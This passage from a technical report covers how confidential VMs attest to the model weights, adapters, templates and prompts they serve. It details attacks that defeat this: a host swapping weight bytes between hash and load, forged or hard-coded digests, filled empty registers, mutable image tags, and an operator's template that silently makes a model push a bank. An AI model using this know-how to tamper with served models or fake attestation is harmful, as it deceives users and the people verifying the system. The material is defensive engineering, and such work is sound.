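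AMD SEV-SNP has no run-time measurement register for the loader to extend, so a second program, the attestation agent, reports the results. For each request from a client to open a connection, it does the following:

1. It creates a new key pair.
2. It assembles a bundle containing the client's random number, AMD's certificates, and the transparency proofs for the VM and its artifacts, including prompts.
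3. It asks the processor for an attestation report and supplies the digests of the public key and the bundle for the report's free field.
4. It adds the report to the bundle and sends both to the client in a certificate for the new key.

The client can recompute both digests and compare them with the signed report, which shows whether the bundle is the one the agent assembled.

This arrangement gives weaker protection than a register if a malicious artifact gets through. In the pickle example, the register kept the digest *e* even after the file had taken over the server. Meta's agent reassembles its evidence for each connection, so an artifact that took over the agent could leave its own digest out of the next bundle and substitute a genuine digest that has a valid proof. Meta therefore depends on refusing bad artifacts before they start and on keeping running ones away from the agent. It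 runs applications in isolated containers and closes the channel for startup files before the first client request arrives.

A user's phone connects to a VM called the orchestrator and checks that VM's evidence. The orchestrator then checks the separate VM that runs the language model, so when the connection opens, the phone relies on the orchestrator's measured code to reject a wrong model.

### Which artifacts to measure besides the weights

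A digest of the weights leaves out many files and settings that affect a model's behaviour.

| Artifact | How it can change the output while the weight file stays the same |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds trained corrections to the weights after they load |
| Chat template and system prompt | Determine the text the model reads around the user's message |
| Tokenizer | Converts text to numbers and back, so exchanging two entries can exchange two words in a reply |
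| Quantization settings | Make the server convert the weights to lower precision as it loads them |
| Compiled kernel cache | Supplies ready-made GPU programs, which may differ from what the source code would produce |
| Server flags and environment variables | Select other files, change limits or turn features on and off |

A common kind of adapter stores two small matrices, *B* and *A*, and the server uses *W* + *BA* in place of the original weight matrix *W*. Suppose a model answers "yes" because "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1. An adapter that adds −1 to the "yes" score and +1 to the "no" score reverses the answer without changing the digest of *W*. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the startup digest also covers the adapter, and the attestation of each inference includes the system prompt.

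Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and can make the model less accurate. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It scored 51.4% with 4-bit weights and 58.9% with 16-bit weights, though the two setups also used different context sizes. The researchers treat the quantized copy as a new artifact. Software in the protected environment makes the copy, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that links the two digests.

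Some servers can instead quantize the weights while loading them, so there is no quantized file to hash. A provider that bills for the full-precision model could then run the cheaper quantized version and still report the correct weight digest. The verifier could detect this only from the server's settings.

Compiled kernels are easy to overlook because the server creates them itself. It saves these GPU programs to speed up the next start, so anyone who can change the saved files can change the computation. Meta logs this cache as a separate artifact, in a list of twelve categories that includes the model, the prompts and a list of trending topics. The tokenizer, chat template and adapters have no category of their own and may be part of the model or container packages. Meta's clients have a policy that names the artifacts whose proofs must be present, so they can reject a certificate that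 lacks any of these proofs.

Even a carefully made list of files to measure can omit one that the loader finds by itself. For example, some loading libraries look for an adapter configuration in the model's folder and apply the adapter automatically. The agent can prevent this by giving the loader a folder that contains only measured files. It should hash the file names along with the contents, because swapping the names of two templates changes which one the server uses.

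Suppose a provider serves a chat model in Confidential Space, with the weights inside the container image. The server uses the chat template stored with the model unless its command line supplies another. The operator starts the VM with a command line that supplies a template adding "If the user asks about loans, recommend Northbank" to every conversation. The launcher downloads the genuine image and records the expected digest, and all the weights are correct, but the model recommends Northbank when users ask about loans.

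A client that checks only the image digest will accept this VM, although the token contains evidence of the change. One field gives the container's full command line, and another gives any commands that replaced the image's defaults. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* shows how a policy can require the second field to be empty, and such a policy would reject this VM. If the operator instead leaves the command line alone and edits a template file that the server downloads at startup, the image digest and both command fields will match those of an unmodified VM. The client can then detect the change only if the server measures the file.

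## Making sure the bytes hashed are the bytes loaded

If the measuring agent and the loader each read the weight file from the host's disk, a hostile host can defeat even an honest agent by returning different bytes for the two reads.

### How a double read works

Linux keeps recently read file data in spare memory, called the page cache, so a second read of the same file usually doesn't reach the disk. In a confidential VM this cache is in protected memory, and the host can't alter it. But the kernel drops cached pages (4 KB pieces of a file) when it needs the memory for something else, and fetches them from the disk again if a program asks for them. The attack exploits the second fetch:

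1. The agent reads the weight file. The host returns the genuine bytes.
2. The agent hashes them and extends a measurement register with the correct digest.
3. The kernel runs short of memory and drops some or all of the file's pages from the cache.
4. The loader reads the same file, and the kernel asks the disk for each missing page.
5. The host has already served these blocks once, so it now returns altered bytes, which the loader uses.

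The register and the event log contain the expected digest, and nothing in the attestation report differs from an honest run.

If the page cache still held the whole file at step 4, the second read would never reach the disk and the attack would fail. But a file larger than free memory can't stay entirely in the cache. Such files are realistic, because the loader can pass weights to the GPU piece by piece, and the VM may have less memory than the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested Nvidia's confidential GPUs using VMs with 64 GB of memory and a GPU with 80 GB. Reading the file in order makes the problem worse, because by the time the agent reaches the end of a large file, the kernel may already have dropped the beginning, which the loader reads first.

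The altered data must fit into the same blocks as the original. A fine-tuned copy of a model usually has the same number of weights in the same layout, so the host can swap it in block by block. The attack therefore works better for someone planting hidden behaviour in a model than for a provider who wants to run a smaller model.

A similar flaw can arise even if the agent reads the disk only once. Devices can't write directly into a confidential VM's protected memory. Instead, they write to an unencrypted shared area called a bounce buffer, and the VM copies the data from there (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, *CVM-Store*, 2026). If the agent hashed the data in the bounce buffer and copied it afterwards, the host could change it between the two steps. Copying the data before hashing it prevents this too.

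### The attack on Linux's measurement system

Bohling, Mueller and colleagues carried out this attack against IMA, Linux's file-measurement feature, in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2020). They also exploited a shortcut in IMA, which rehashes a file only if it detects a change. When a malicious disk changes its own contents, the kernel detects no write, so IMA doesn't rehash the file.

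In their threat model, the attacker controls the disk or its firmware, but not the TPM or the boot settings. On a physical computer, an attacker could gain this control by tampering with the drive in the factory, in transit or during maintenance. A malicious host has the same control over a confidential VM's disk from the start.

The researchers modified QEMU's virtual disk to return genuine data on the first read of a chosen region and replace the data with a fixed byte value on later reads. The VM had 512 MiB of memory and ran Ubuntu 20.04, with IMA set to block any program whose hash didn't match its stored value. The target program contained a large array of zeros and printed a message for any entry that wasn't zero.

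A 1 MiB program that checked its array immediately was safe, because its pages were still in the cache. When the program was about one and a half times as large as the VM's memory, the attack altered 201,202 of the array's 201,216 pages, and IMA let the program run.

They also tested smaller programs that waited two minutes while another process used up memory, then checked the array. The table gives the average share of the array that the attack altered when the array was in the program's code section. Results for the data section were similar.

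| Program size | Other process uses 1 MiB | 128 MiB | 256 MiB | 384 MiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 64 MiB | 0% | 1% | 64% | 100% |
| 256 MiB | 12% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| 384 MiB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to model weights. A file that took up three quarters of the VM's memory lost nearly all its cached pages even when the other process used almost no memory. So a weight file can lose its cached pages even if it is smaller than the VM's total memory.

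In a final test, the researchers ran the 1 MiB program, emptied the page cache manually, and ran the program again. The second run used a completely altered array, and IMA did not detect the change. A model server that restarts its loader without rebooting the VM could be vulnerable to the same problem.

The attack is hard to time because Linux sometimes read the target region while mounting the disk, so the program ran on the third read instead of the second. An attacker who switches too early supplies altered bytes for hashing, and IMA detects the change. Bohling and colleagues expected to find the conditions for the attack mainly on small embedded controllers. Servers have far more memory, but model weights can fill it.

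They proposed several defences. The kernel could check each block every time it reads it, as dm-verity and fs-verity, a related Linux feature, already did. The disk could use authenticated encryption. The kernel could also reread random blocks to catch a disk that returns different data the second time, or IMA could record a separate digest for each block. They suspected that a TPM would be too slow to record a digest for every 4 KB block, so they suggested blocks of about 4 MiB. They objected to dm-verity and fs-verity mainly because neither could anchor its hashes in a TPM, which left a remote verifier with weaker evidence.

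Linux has since closed much of that gap. In version 5.15, the kernel can record the configuration of disk layers such as dm-verity in IMA's log (Linux kernel documentation, *dm-ima*). *Merge tag 'integrity-v5.19'* (Torvalds, 2022) added support for including fs-verity digests in IMA's measurement list in May 2022. Administrators have to turn on both features in IMA's policy. With an ordinary whole-file hash, IMA still doesn't check later reads.

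### Loading from memory the host can't change

The simplest remedy is to follow the measure-before-use procedure and keep the whole copy in protected memory until the loader has used it. A filesystem held in memory works, provided the VM doesn't swap memory out to an unprotected disk. The page cache isn't good enough, because the kernel can drop its pages. The copy of a 140 GB model takes up 140 GB of memory, at least until the GPU has received the weights.

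An agent that also loads the model needs much less protected memory, because it can process the file in chunks. It reads each chunk into that memory, adds it to a running hash, and passes the same buffer to the GPU, so it reads each byte from disk only once. But it doesn't know the digest until it has processed the last chunk, when all the weights are already loaded. The server can't parse the file's header or run the model until the agent has recorded the digest, because the model must be measured before use.

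This remedy requires changes to the inference server, and it can be slow. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so several loading processes can't easily share the work. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, SHA-256 ran at about 1 GB/s inside a confidential VM, while plain disk reads reached 6.56 GB/s. At those speeds, reading 140 GB takes about 21 seconds and hashing it takes about 140 seconds.

The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights only once, at startup, so it needs one of these arrangements or a check on every read. If it read the weights once to hash them and again to load them, and the two reads returned different bytes, every later attestation would be wrong.

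Signing the weights doesn't guarantee that the bytes checked are the bytes loaded. Tools such as Sigstore Model Transparency let a publisher sign model files and let users check the signature after downloading them. The tool reads and hashes the file to check the signature, and the loader then reads the file again. The host can change the disk between the two reads, which is the reason Tinfoil gives for not relying on signatures. A better signature algorithm wouldn't help, because the tool checks the original file, whose signature is valid. The check is useful only if the loader reads from the same protected copy that the tool hashed.

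### Encrypting the disk

If the weights don't fit in memory, the VM can store them on the host's disk with authenticated encryption. It computes a short tag for each block, using a key the host doesn't have, and rejects any block that doesn't match its tag. Bohling and colleagues considered encryption an efficient defence, because an attacker without the key can't construct a valid block with chosen contents.

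The attacker can still return an old block with its old tag. Sommer and colleagues warn that restoring an earlier version of the weights could bring back a known vulnerability, such as a backdoor. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page notes that dm-integrity, the Linux layer that adds tags to a disk, authenticates each sector separately and has no root hash. The host could therefore combine old and new sectors.

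If the VM creates a new key at each boot, as in Google's Confidential Space, and writes the weights only once, the host has no earlier version to return. A disk that must survive restarts needs other proof that its contents are current, such as a counter that a trusted outside service keeps.

A verifier also can't determine from encryption which model is on the disk, since anyone with the key can write valid blocks. The agent still has to hash the weights in protected memory as it writes them, and record the digest. The header that describes the encryption needs protection too, because the host can edit it.

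### Checking every read against a root hash

dm-verity avoids both the secret key and the risk of old blocks. It uses a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces many digests to one. Somebody builds the tree before the VM starts, and the VM receives the final digest, called the root hash, from a source it trusts. The data and the rest of the tree can stay on the host's disk.

Model weights of 140 GB divide into about 34.2 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so 128 digests fit in one block. The tool that builds the tree packs the digests of the data blocks into hash blocks, hashes those, and repeats until only one block remains:

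| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 |
| Hashes, level 1 | 267,029 |
| Hashes, level 2 | 2,087 |
| Hashes, level 3 | 17 |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 |

The root hash is the digest of the single block at level 4. The four levels contain 269,134 blocks, or about 1.10 GB, which adds 0.8% to the size of the weights.

When a program reads a data block, the kernel hashes the block and compares the result with the digest stored at level 1. It then checks the level 1 block against level 2, and so on up to the root hash. A host that changes one weight also has to change the digest at level 1, which changes the level 1 block's own digest at level 2. The changes continue up to level 4, whose digest then no longer matches the root hash. The host can't change the root hash because the VM holds it in protected memory, so the read fails and the program never receives the altered block.

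For each block, the kernel climbs the hash tree only until it reaches a hash block it has already checked. When blocks are read in order, it usually finds one at level 1. The kernel doesn't recheck a page while the page stays in protected memory. If it drops the page and fetches it from the disk again, it repeats the check, so the double-read attack fails.

Two optional settings undo this protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page warns that `check_at_most_once` checks each data block only on its first read and can't detect tampering while the system runs. This brings back the double-read problem. The other setting, `ignore_corruption`, logs a bad block but still passes it to the program. A verifier must check that the measured configuration uses neither.

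dm-verity protects a whole read-only disk, whereas fs-verity protects single files on a writable filesystem. This suits an adapter that arrives after boot. The agent turns on fs-verity for the file, and the kernel reads the file once to build its tree and makes the contents read-only. The agent then asks the kernel for the file's digest and records it. The kernel checks later reads against the same tree.

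The fs-verity digest isn't the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file, so a verifier can't compare it with a published checksum. fs-verity also doesn't protect the file's name, so another program could delete the file or replace it. The agent should therefore pass its open file to the loader, because opening the path again could open a different file.

Checking every read takes extra time. Sommer and colleagues compared several kinds of protection on a fast disk in a confidential VM. The last column gives the estimated time to read a 140 GB model at the speeds they measured.

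| Disk protection | Read speed | Time to read 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 GB/s | 21 s |
| Encryption without tags (AES-XTS) | 4.10 GB/s | 34 s |
| Authenticated encryption (AES-XTS with SHA-256) | 4.11 GB/s | 34 s |
| Authenticated encryption (AEGIS-128) | 5.07 GB/s | 28 s |
| dm-verity | 2.53 GB/s | 55 s |

dm-verity was the slowest, but for a server that loads its weights once and runs for days, an extra half-minute matters little. It matters more for a service that often starts new VMs to meet demand.

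Sommer and colleagues argue that most of the slowdown comes from how the layers combine. Their system, CVM-Store, bypasses the kernel's disk drivers and decrypts data while other transfers are under way. It reads large objects 1–19% slower than the raw disk, with encryption, integrity checks and protection against old data turned on. For files that never change, such as weights, it uses a fixed Merkle tree.

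### Tinfoil's Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap applies dm-verity to model weights. It works in six steps:

1. The user names a model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and gives the exact revision. Modelwrap downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums, and arranges them in a fixed layout.
2. Modelwrap packs the files into an EROFS image, a Linux filesystem format for data that never changes.
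3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root hash.
4. Tinfoil puts the root hash under the measured kernel command line. For customers' deployments, a configuration file lists the root hash, and the command line fixes the digest of that file.
5. When the VM boots, its software opens the image through dm-verity and mounts it read-only.
6. The inference server, for example vLLM, reads the weights as ordinary files. The kernel checks each block as it comes from the disk and returns an error if the block doesn't match.

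Step 1 pins the revision because a model's name on Hugging Face can point to different files over time. Tinfoil also fixes the file layout and build tools in numbered versions, so anyone can rebuild a public model's image and get the same root hash. A client can then match the hash in the attestation evidence to files it can download.

In step 5, the VM must not trust anything on the disk that the root hash doesn't cover. Disk images in this format normally begin with a header that describes the tree, and the host could alter that header. The code documentation in Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) explains that the VM ignores the header and calculates the data size and other settings from values that the attestation already covers.

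The owner of a private model builds the image from their own files and can encrypt it, releasing the key only to a VM that passes attestation. Encryption keeps the weights secret, and dm-verity detects changes to the image.

With Modelwrap, the attestation evidence commits to the root hash at boot, before the VM has read any weights, and the kernel then enforces that hash. No program has to report a weight digest at run time, so an attacker can't gain anything by submitting a false one. The client still depends on the measured boot software to set up dm-verity correctly, and on the measured configuration to point the inference server at the mounted image.

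Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models. Building the image took 5 seconds for Gemma 3 270M (549 MB), about 4 minutes for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and about 13 minutes for Kimi K2 (554 GB). Each model's image needs to be built only once. The tree added about 0.8% to the size of each image, which matches the calculated overhead.

Loading the weights from a fast disk with an empty cache took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without. Sommer and colleagues' figures imply an increase of about 160% on different hardware. Using dm-verity doesn't slow inference, because the server stops reading the disk once the weights are in GPU memory.

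dm-verity checks data faster in Linux 6.19, which Tinfoil said in June 2026 that it planned to use. That release includes a patch by Biggers (2025), *dm-verity: use 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing when supported*, that lets dm-verity hash two data blocks at a time, nearly doubling hashing speed on some processors. Biggers measured roughly 35% more throughput for reads with an empty cache, but noted that the figure varied a lot between runs. If Tinfoil saw the same gain, a load that takes 100 seconds without checks and 180 seconds with them would take about 133 seconds with the faster checks.

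### The copy to the GPU

dm-verity checks weights as they enter the VM's memory but doesn't protect them from later changes there. Bratus, D’Cunha and colleagues, in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, demonstrated this kind of change on a login program in 2008. After the TPM had recorded the program's digest, they used kernel access to change one instruction in memory, and the program then accepted wrong passwords. The digest in the TPM stayed the same. The host can't make such a change in a confidential VM, but an intruder who controls the VM's kernel can.

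The weights then cross the connection between the processor and the GPU, where the host can observe and tamper with them. In Nvidia's design for confidential GPUs, the VM and the GPU agree on secret keys. Software in the VM encrypts data and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts it and checks its integrity before storing it in protected GPU memory. A counter prevents the host from replaying an old transfer.

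Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of transfer on an H100 GPU. They found some unencrypted control data, which could let an attacker reorder or drop certain commands, but they didn't demonstrate a change to model weights. Weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. Because important parts of CUDA are closed source, the researchers rated the protection of that path as unknown. They reasoned that CUDA must encrypt weights the way Nvidia describes, but they couldn't confirm it from the code.

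Even if the transfer is secure, the GPU doesn't measure the weights it receives. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what GPU attestation covers:

- the hardware configuration
- the firmware
- the state of the hardware at startup and while running
- the driver microcode, which is code that runs on the GPU's own small processors
- signed data in Nvidia's own format

The GPU's report doesn't include measurements of model weights. Gu and colleagues found that it contains 64 measurement records, which hold hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. A verifier can use the report to establish that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not which model the GPU has in memory.

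GPU attestation also doesn't cover the main Nvidia driver, which runs in the VM's kernel. In the 2025 forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver sends it and doesn't check the driver directly. The modified driver could therefore pass if it sent the expected firmware.

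That driver negotiates the keys for the encrypted connection. If an attacker can replace it, the encryption no longer guarantees that the GPU receives the weights the loader sent. The VM's boot chain therefore has to cover the driver. One way to do this is to put the driver on a root filesystem that dm-verity protects. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* likewise puts the driver and the inference server in the VM's image, and requires the operator to register the image's digest before any production keys are released.

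A verifier therefore needs evidence from both devices. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes combining a TDX quote for the VM with a separate Nvidia report for the GPU, on a newer generation of GPUs. The weight digest comes from the VM and describes the file that the loader read. Neither the digest nor the GPU report would reveal that the loader had quantized the weights or merged an adapter into them while loading them.

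## How a report can show the expected hash when other weights are loaded

In a double read, a hostile host tricks a measuring agent that works as intended. If the agent itself is malicious, it can submit a hard-coded copy of the expected digest while the server loads other weights, without any help from the host.

### Two agents that submit the same digest

Let registers and digests again be two-digit numbers, and let H be the remainder after division by 97. A client pays for weights whose digest is 35. On one machine, an honest agent hashes the weight file, gets 35 and submits it, and the server loads that file. On another machine, a dishonest agent submits 35 without hashing anything, and the server loads weights whose digest is 62.

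| | Honest agent | Dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the agent's own program file | 12 | 58 |
| Digest of the weights in use | 35 | 62 |
| Digest the agent submits | 35 | 35 |
| Register, if only the agent writes to it | 35 | 35 |
| Register, if an earlier boot stage records the agent first | 71 | 15 |

If only the agent writes to the register, both machines end with the same register value and event log, and each has a valid hardware signature. The reports differ only if the agent's program file was measured before the agent started. An earlier stage can record that measurement in the same register, as in the last row, or in another one, or the launch measurement can cover the file.

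A register value of 71 does not by itself prove that the honest agent ran. Any program that finds the register empty can produce the same value by submitting 12 and then 35. The agent's entry is therefore evidence only if measured code wrote it before any unmeasured code could run.

The same problem exists one level down, in the operating system. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable attestation is hopeless without hardware support, because a compromised operating system can send a remote party exactly what an uncompromised one would send.

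An earlier measurement also can't help if the provider puts the dishonest agent in its official image, unless somebody has reviewed the source code and rebuilt the image.

### What each kind of alteration changes

A false result can come from changing the agent, its settings, the log or the register's starting state. These changes leave different traces.

| What is altered | Does an earlier measurement change? | What would reveal it |
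|---|---|---|
| The agent, inside the measured image | Yes, the launch measurement or a boot register | Comparing that measurement with a reference value built from reviewed source code |
| The agent, on a disk that no earlier stage measured | No | Nothing in the report |
| The path, so that a genuine agent hashes one file while the server loads another | Only if a measurement covers the settings that name the paths | Comparing the two paths in the measured settings |
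| The log, where another privileged program submits the expected digest in the agent's name | Only if that program is part of the measured image | A duplicate or misplaced entry, if the genuine agent also wrote one |
| A register that no honest code has written to, which an attacker fills with the expected digests | No | A separate record of the same boot, such as another set of registers |

The path problem can arise without an attacker. An operator might update the server's command line to load `/models/b` but forget to change the agent's settings, which still name `/models/a`. Both programs are genuine, but the agent submits a correct digest of a file the server doesn't load. Having both programs read the path from a single setting removes the risk, as does having the agent pass its open file to the loader.

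zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) found a closely related problem in dstack, Phala Network's open-source system for running containers in TDX machines. When a dstack VM starts, it records the digest of a compose file, which lists the containers to run. This file can identify a container image by a tag such as `latest`, and anybody who controls the image repository can attach the tag to a different image. The VM downloads the new image at its next boot, and the attestation still looks valid because the compose file hasn't changed.

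zkSecurity rated this finding as medium severity and recommended that dstack reject any image that the compose file doesn't identify by digest. Phala agreed to make digests a requirement for production in its documentation and examples. A client should still read the compose file, since a documented rule doesn't stop a provider from using a tag.

Forged entries are possible because a register doesn't record who extended it. On Linux, a program with root privileges can extend any of the four TDX registers. Suppose a genuine agent measures the substitute weights and records their hash, 62, and an intruder's program then submits the expected hash, 35, with the label "model weights". The log replays correctly because both entries went into the register. A verifier that searches the log for 35 will accept the machine, while one that requires exactly one entry for weights will reject it. If the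 intruder stops the agent before it records anything, the log contains only the forged entry, and both verifiers accept the machine.

A successful replay is easy to over-interpret. dstack's verifier returns a result called `event_log_verified`, which means only that the digests in the log reproduce the register value. After a report from outside researchers, Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) acknowledged that users could think someone had also judged the log's contents. Phala clarified the documentation.

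### Two earlier failures on ordinary computers

Both weaknesses, a measuring program that reports false information about itself and a register left empty, appeared on physical computers before anyone used confidential VMs to serve AI models.

On a PC, the chain of measurements starts with a small part of the BIOS, the firmware that runs at power-on. This part measures the rest of the firmware and sends the result to the TPM. In *BIOS Chronomancy* (2013), Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues changed 51 bytes of the firmware on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop, and the altered firmware then sent the TPM the measurement of clean firmware. A verifier would have concluded that the BIOS was unmodified. The researchers expected the attack to work widely, because every implementation they had seen kept the starting code in firmware that could be modified.

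They also built malware that survived attempts to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy. A measuring agent that installs its own updates carries the same risk, because a compromised agent can falsely report that it installed the clean version. An operator who suspects the agent has been compromised should instead start a new VM from a measured image.

Their remedy was to have the firmware compute a checksum of itself and to measure, with the TPM's help, how long that takes. Clean firmware always takes the same time, while altered firmware takes longer because it has to do extra work to produce the right checksum. *BootKeeper* (2019), a later work on checking boot firmware, says this method greatly improved trust in remote attestation but requires a complicated architecture. It also describes later computers in which the hardware fixes the starting code so that malware can't rewrite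 it.

Confidential VMs avoid the 2013 problem at the first link in the measurement chain, because the firmware never reports its own launch measurement. But a measuring agent has the same problem as the Dell firmware if no earlier stage has measured it.

The flaw known as TPM Carte Blanche involved no false code in the boot chain. A TPM can keep several sets of registers, one for each hash function it supports. Google's *CVE-2021-42299* describes how the firmware of Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 recorded its measurements only in the SHA-1 set. If the SHA-256 set was also enabled, its corresponding registers were still zero when the operating system started. An attacker with access to the device could boot an operating system of their choice and fill the empty registers with the measurements of a healthy Windows startup. The TPM would then sign those values with a legitimate key. A tool written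 by Google used this flaw to obtain a health certificate from Microsoft's attestation service.

The TPM worked as designed, and the attacker did not need to break a hash function. The SHA-1 registers still held the firmware's real measurements, so a verifier that requested both sets of registers could have detected that they recorded different boots.

An AI service on TDX can have this flaw if its clients check for the agent's and the model's digests in RTMR[3], which Google Cloud's standard boot chain leaves empty. On a stock image with a writable disk, any program running as root can extend the register with those two public digests, even if the agent never ran.

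Some hardware faults can empty a register later. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that reset certain TPMs while the rest of the computer kept running. The attacker could then measure parts of the system again and leave out evidence of the intrusion.

### Closing a register after loading

A separator is an entry that marks the end of a phase. After the agent records the last artifact, it extends the register with a fixed value that can't be mistaken for a measurement. In the toy example, 99 would work because remainders after division by 97 never exceed 96.

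Suppose the genuine agent has recorded the substitute weights, and an intruder adds the expected digest after the separator:

| Entry | Meaning | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Agent's program file | 12 |
| 62 | Weights in use | 1 |
| 99 | Separator | 5 |
| 35 | Intruder's entry | 50 |

A verifier that reads only the entries before the separator finds 62 and rejects the machine. The intruder can't move 35 ahead of the separator, because the replayed log would no longer end at 50.

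Programs can still extend the register after a separator, so the verifier must either ignore later entries or reject any machine that has them. Rejection is stricter, but it lets any program running as root make a healthy machine fail attestation by adding one entry.

The agent must write the separator before it starts the server. Otherwise, a malicious artifact or an attacker who has broken into the server can add entries to the loading phase. Other services that run as root during startup can also add entries before the separator, and hashing a large model may give them minutes to do so, so the image should start as few of these services as possible.

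Separators protect a register only if trusted code writes to it first. On the Surface Pro 3, an attacker who filled the empty registers could have written any separators the expected log contained. Google found that IMA did record a digest of the firmware's registers in a different SHA-256 register, and compared this entry to a separator between firmware measurements and later ones. The attacker could avoid that entry by using a kernel without IMA.

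Confidential Space has its own separator. Go's *coscel* (2024), the documentation of a software package for the service's log format, lists ten kinds of entry, including the container image's digest, its command-line arguments, its environment variables and a launch separator. The separator is empty if the launch succeeded and contains an error message if it failed. Each entry's digest covers the whole record, including its type, so nobody can relabel an environment variable as an image digest without making the replay fail. The documentation doesn't specify how a verifier should treat entries after the separator, so a client has to find out what its verification service does with them.

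In dstack, the system writes ten entries to RTMR3 during startup, according to Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026). Three are empty markers:

- `system-preparing` comes first.
- `boot-mr-done` follows the digest of the compose file and the identifiers of the application and the VM.
- `system-ready` comes last, after entries about the key service, the operating system image and the storage.

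dstack hashes each entry's name together with its content, so the names have the same protection as the values. Applications can add entries of their own through a program called the guest agent. A verifier should therefore take the compose file's digest from its place before `boot-mr-done`, even if an entry with the same name appears again later.

If a dstack container hashes the model weights and reports the hash this way, its entry comes after `system-ready`. The entry is only as reliable as the container's code. The compose file identifies that code if it includes the image's digest.

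Closing a register with a separator also prevents the agent from recording a second model in the same phase. To record another model, the provider has to start a new VM, or define a new phase with its own entries and update every verifier to read it.

### Spoiling a register when something looks wrong

An older technique deliberately makes attestation fail. Sailer and colleagues (2004) describe it in *Measurement Bypass-Protection*, for a system that measured files on Linux. When the software can't measure correctly, or detects a possible attempt to bypass measurement, it extends the register with a random number, then deletes the number without logging it. Nobody can then produce a log that matches the register until the machine restarts.

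The system responds this way when it runs out of memory while creating a log entry, when it receives a request to write to a measured file that a program still has open, or when something tries to reach the disk or the kernel's memory through a low-level interface. The machine keeps working, which suits an operator who would rather lose attestation than the service. In the researchers' experiments, normal use never triggered this response.

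A measuring agent could also spoil the register if it detected another program opening it for writing. The expected digest might still appear in the log, but replaying the log would no longer reproduce the register's value. This works only while an uncompromised agent or kernel can spoil the register, so it can't stop an intruder who already controls the kernel.

### Keeping system and application entries apart

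Using separate registers for the operating system and the application makes forged system entries easier to detect. In dstack, RTMR0 to RTMR2 describe the virtual hardware, the kernel, its command line and the initrd, and RTMR3 describes the application. dstack's attestation guide explains how to build the image from source and calculate the launch measurement and the first three registers in advance, given the number of processors and the amount of memory. If a program running as root adds an entry to one of those three registers, the register's value no longer matches the calculated one, and the verifier rejects the machine without interpreting the entry.

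RTMR3 is harder to predict because one of its ten startup entries identifies the key service the VM connected to, which can change from boot to boot. A verifier therefore has to replay the log and examine each entry, which leaves more room for mistakes such as accepting a duplicate.

Phala's tutorial recommends a field called MR-CONFIG-ID for checking which application the VM runs. QEMU sets this 48-byte field on the host before boot, and nothing inside the VM, including an intruder, can change it. In its simplest form, the field contains the digest of the compose file, so the client can calculate the expected value beforehand.

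But the untrusted host can set the field to the expected value and supply a different compose file. As zkSecurity explains, the setup program inside the VM compares the compose file's digest with the field, as Contrast does with its policy, and stops if they differ. The field is therefore useful only if the client knows that the VM runs that setup program. The tutorial's sample code checks the quote's signature and the field, but not the launch measurement or the boot registers. A client that copied only that code would accept a VM even if the host had replaced its operating system with one that skips the comparison.

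Imamura lists the checks a verifier must make for Confidential Containers, a project with a similar design. The verifier first compares the launch measurement with its reference value to confirm that the expected container software and policy engine are running. It then checks the field that holds the policy's digest, and only after that checks the container's digest inside the policy.

AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, can avoid run-time entries. Phala's *Attestation Integration* explains that registers PCR0 to PCR2 hold measurements of the operating system, the application and additional configuration, generated when the enclave's image is built. If the builder puts the model weights in the image, no program has to report their digest later, so a dishonest agent has no such report to forge. Each new model then needs a new image. Imamura notes that Nitro Enclaves depend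 on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation, so the client must also trust the hypervisor.

### Limiting which programs can write entries

If the agent is the only program that can extend the register, an intruder in the inference server can't forge an entry without first taking over the agent or the kernel. Linux's usual permissions don't enforce this restriction, because they give every root program the same access.

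Thomas and colleagues enforce a stricter rule with SELinux, a Linux feature that labels programs and files and controls which labels can interact. Their main example is a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive each message, rewrite it, filter it and send it on. SELinux gives each program access only to the folders it needs, so no message can skip the filter. The researchers fix these rules at boot, and a root program can't relax them unless it compromises the kernel.

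The same arrangement would suit a measuring agent. One label could allow only the agent to write to the register and to the folder that holds the weights, and another could let the server read the weights but change nothing. SELinux assigns labels to programs partly by the file they start from. Thomas and colleagues also set IMA to block their sensitive programs if the files don't match the required hashes, so an attacker can't run a modified copy under the original program's label. They measured a performance overhead of about 1.3% for attestation.

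These restrictions depend on the kernel. An attacker who controls it can ignore every label, so the researchers also use a tool that inspects the running kernel for signs of tampering.

In 2025, Confidential Space's launcher ran as root without such limits, so Pey and colleagues recommended sandboxing it and applying AppArmor profiles to all processes in the VM. With these profiles, a program that escaped the container would no longer have the launcher's access to the registers.

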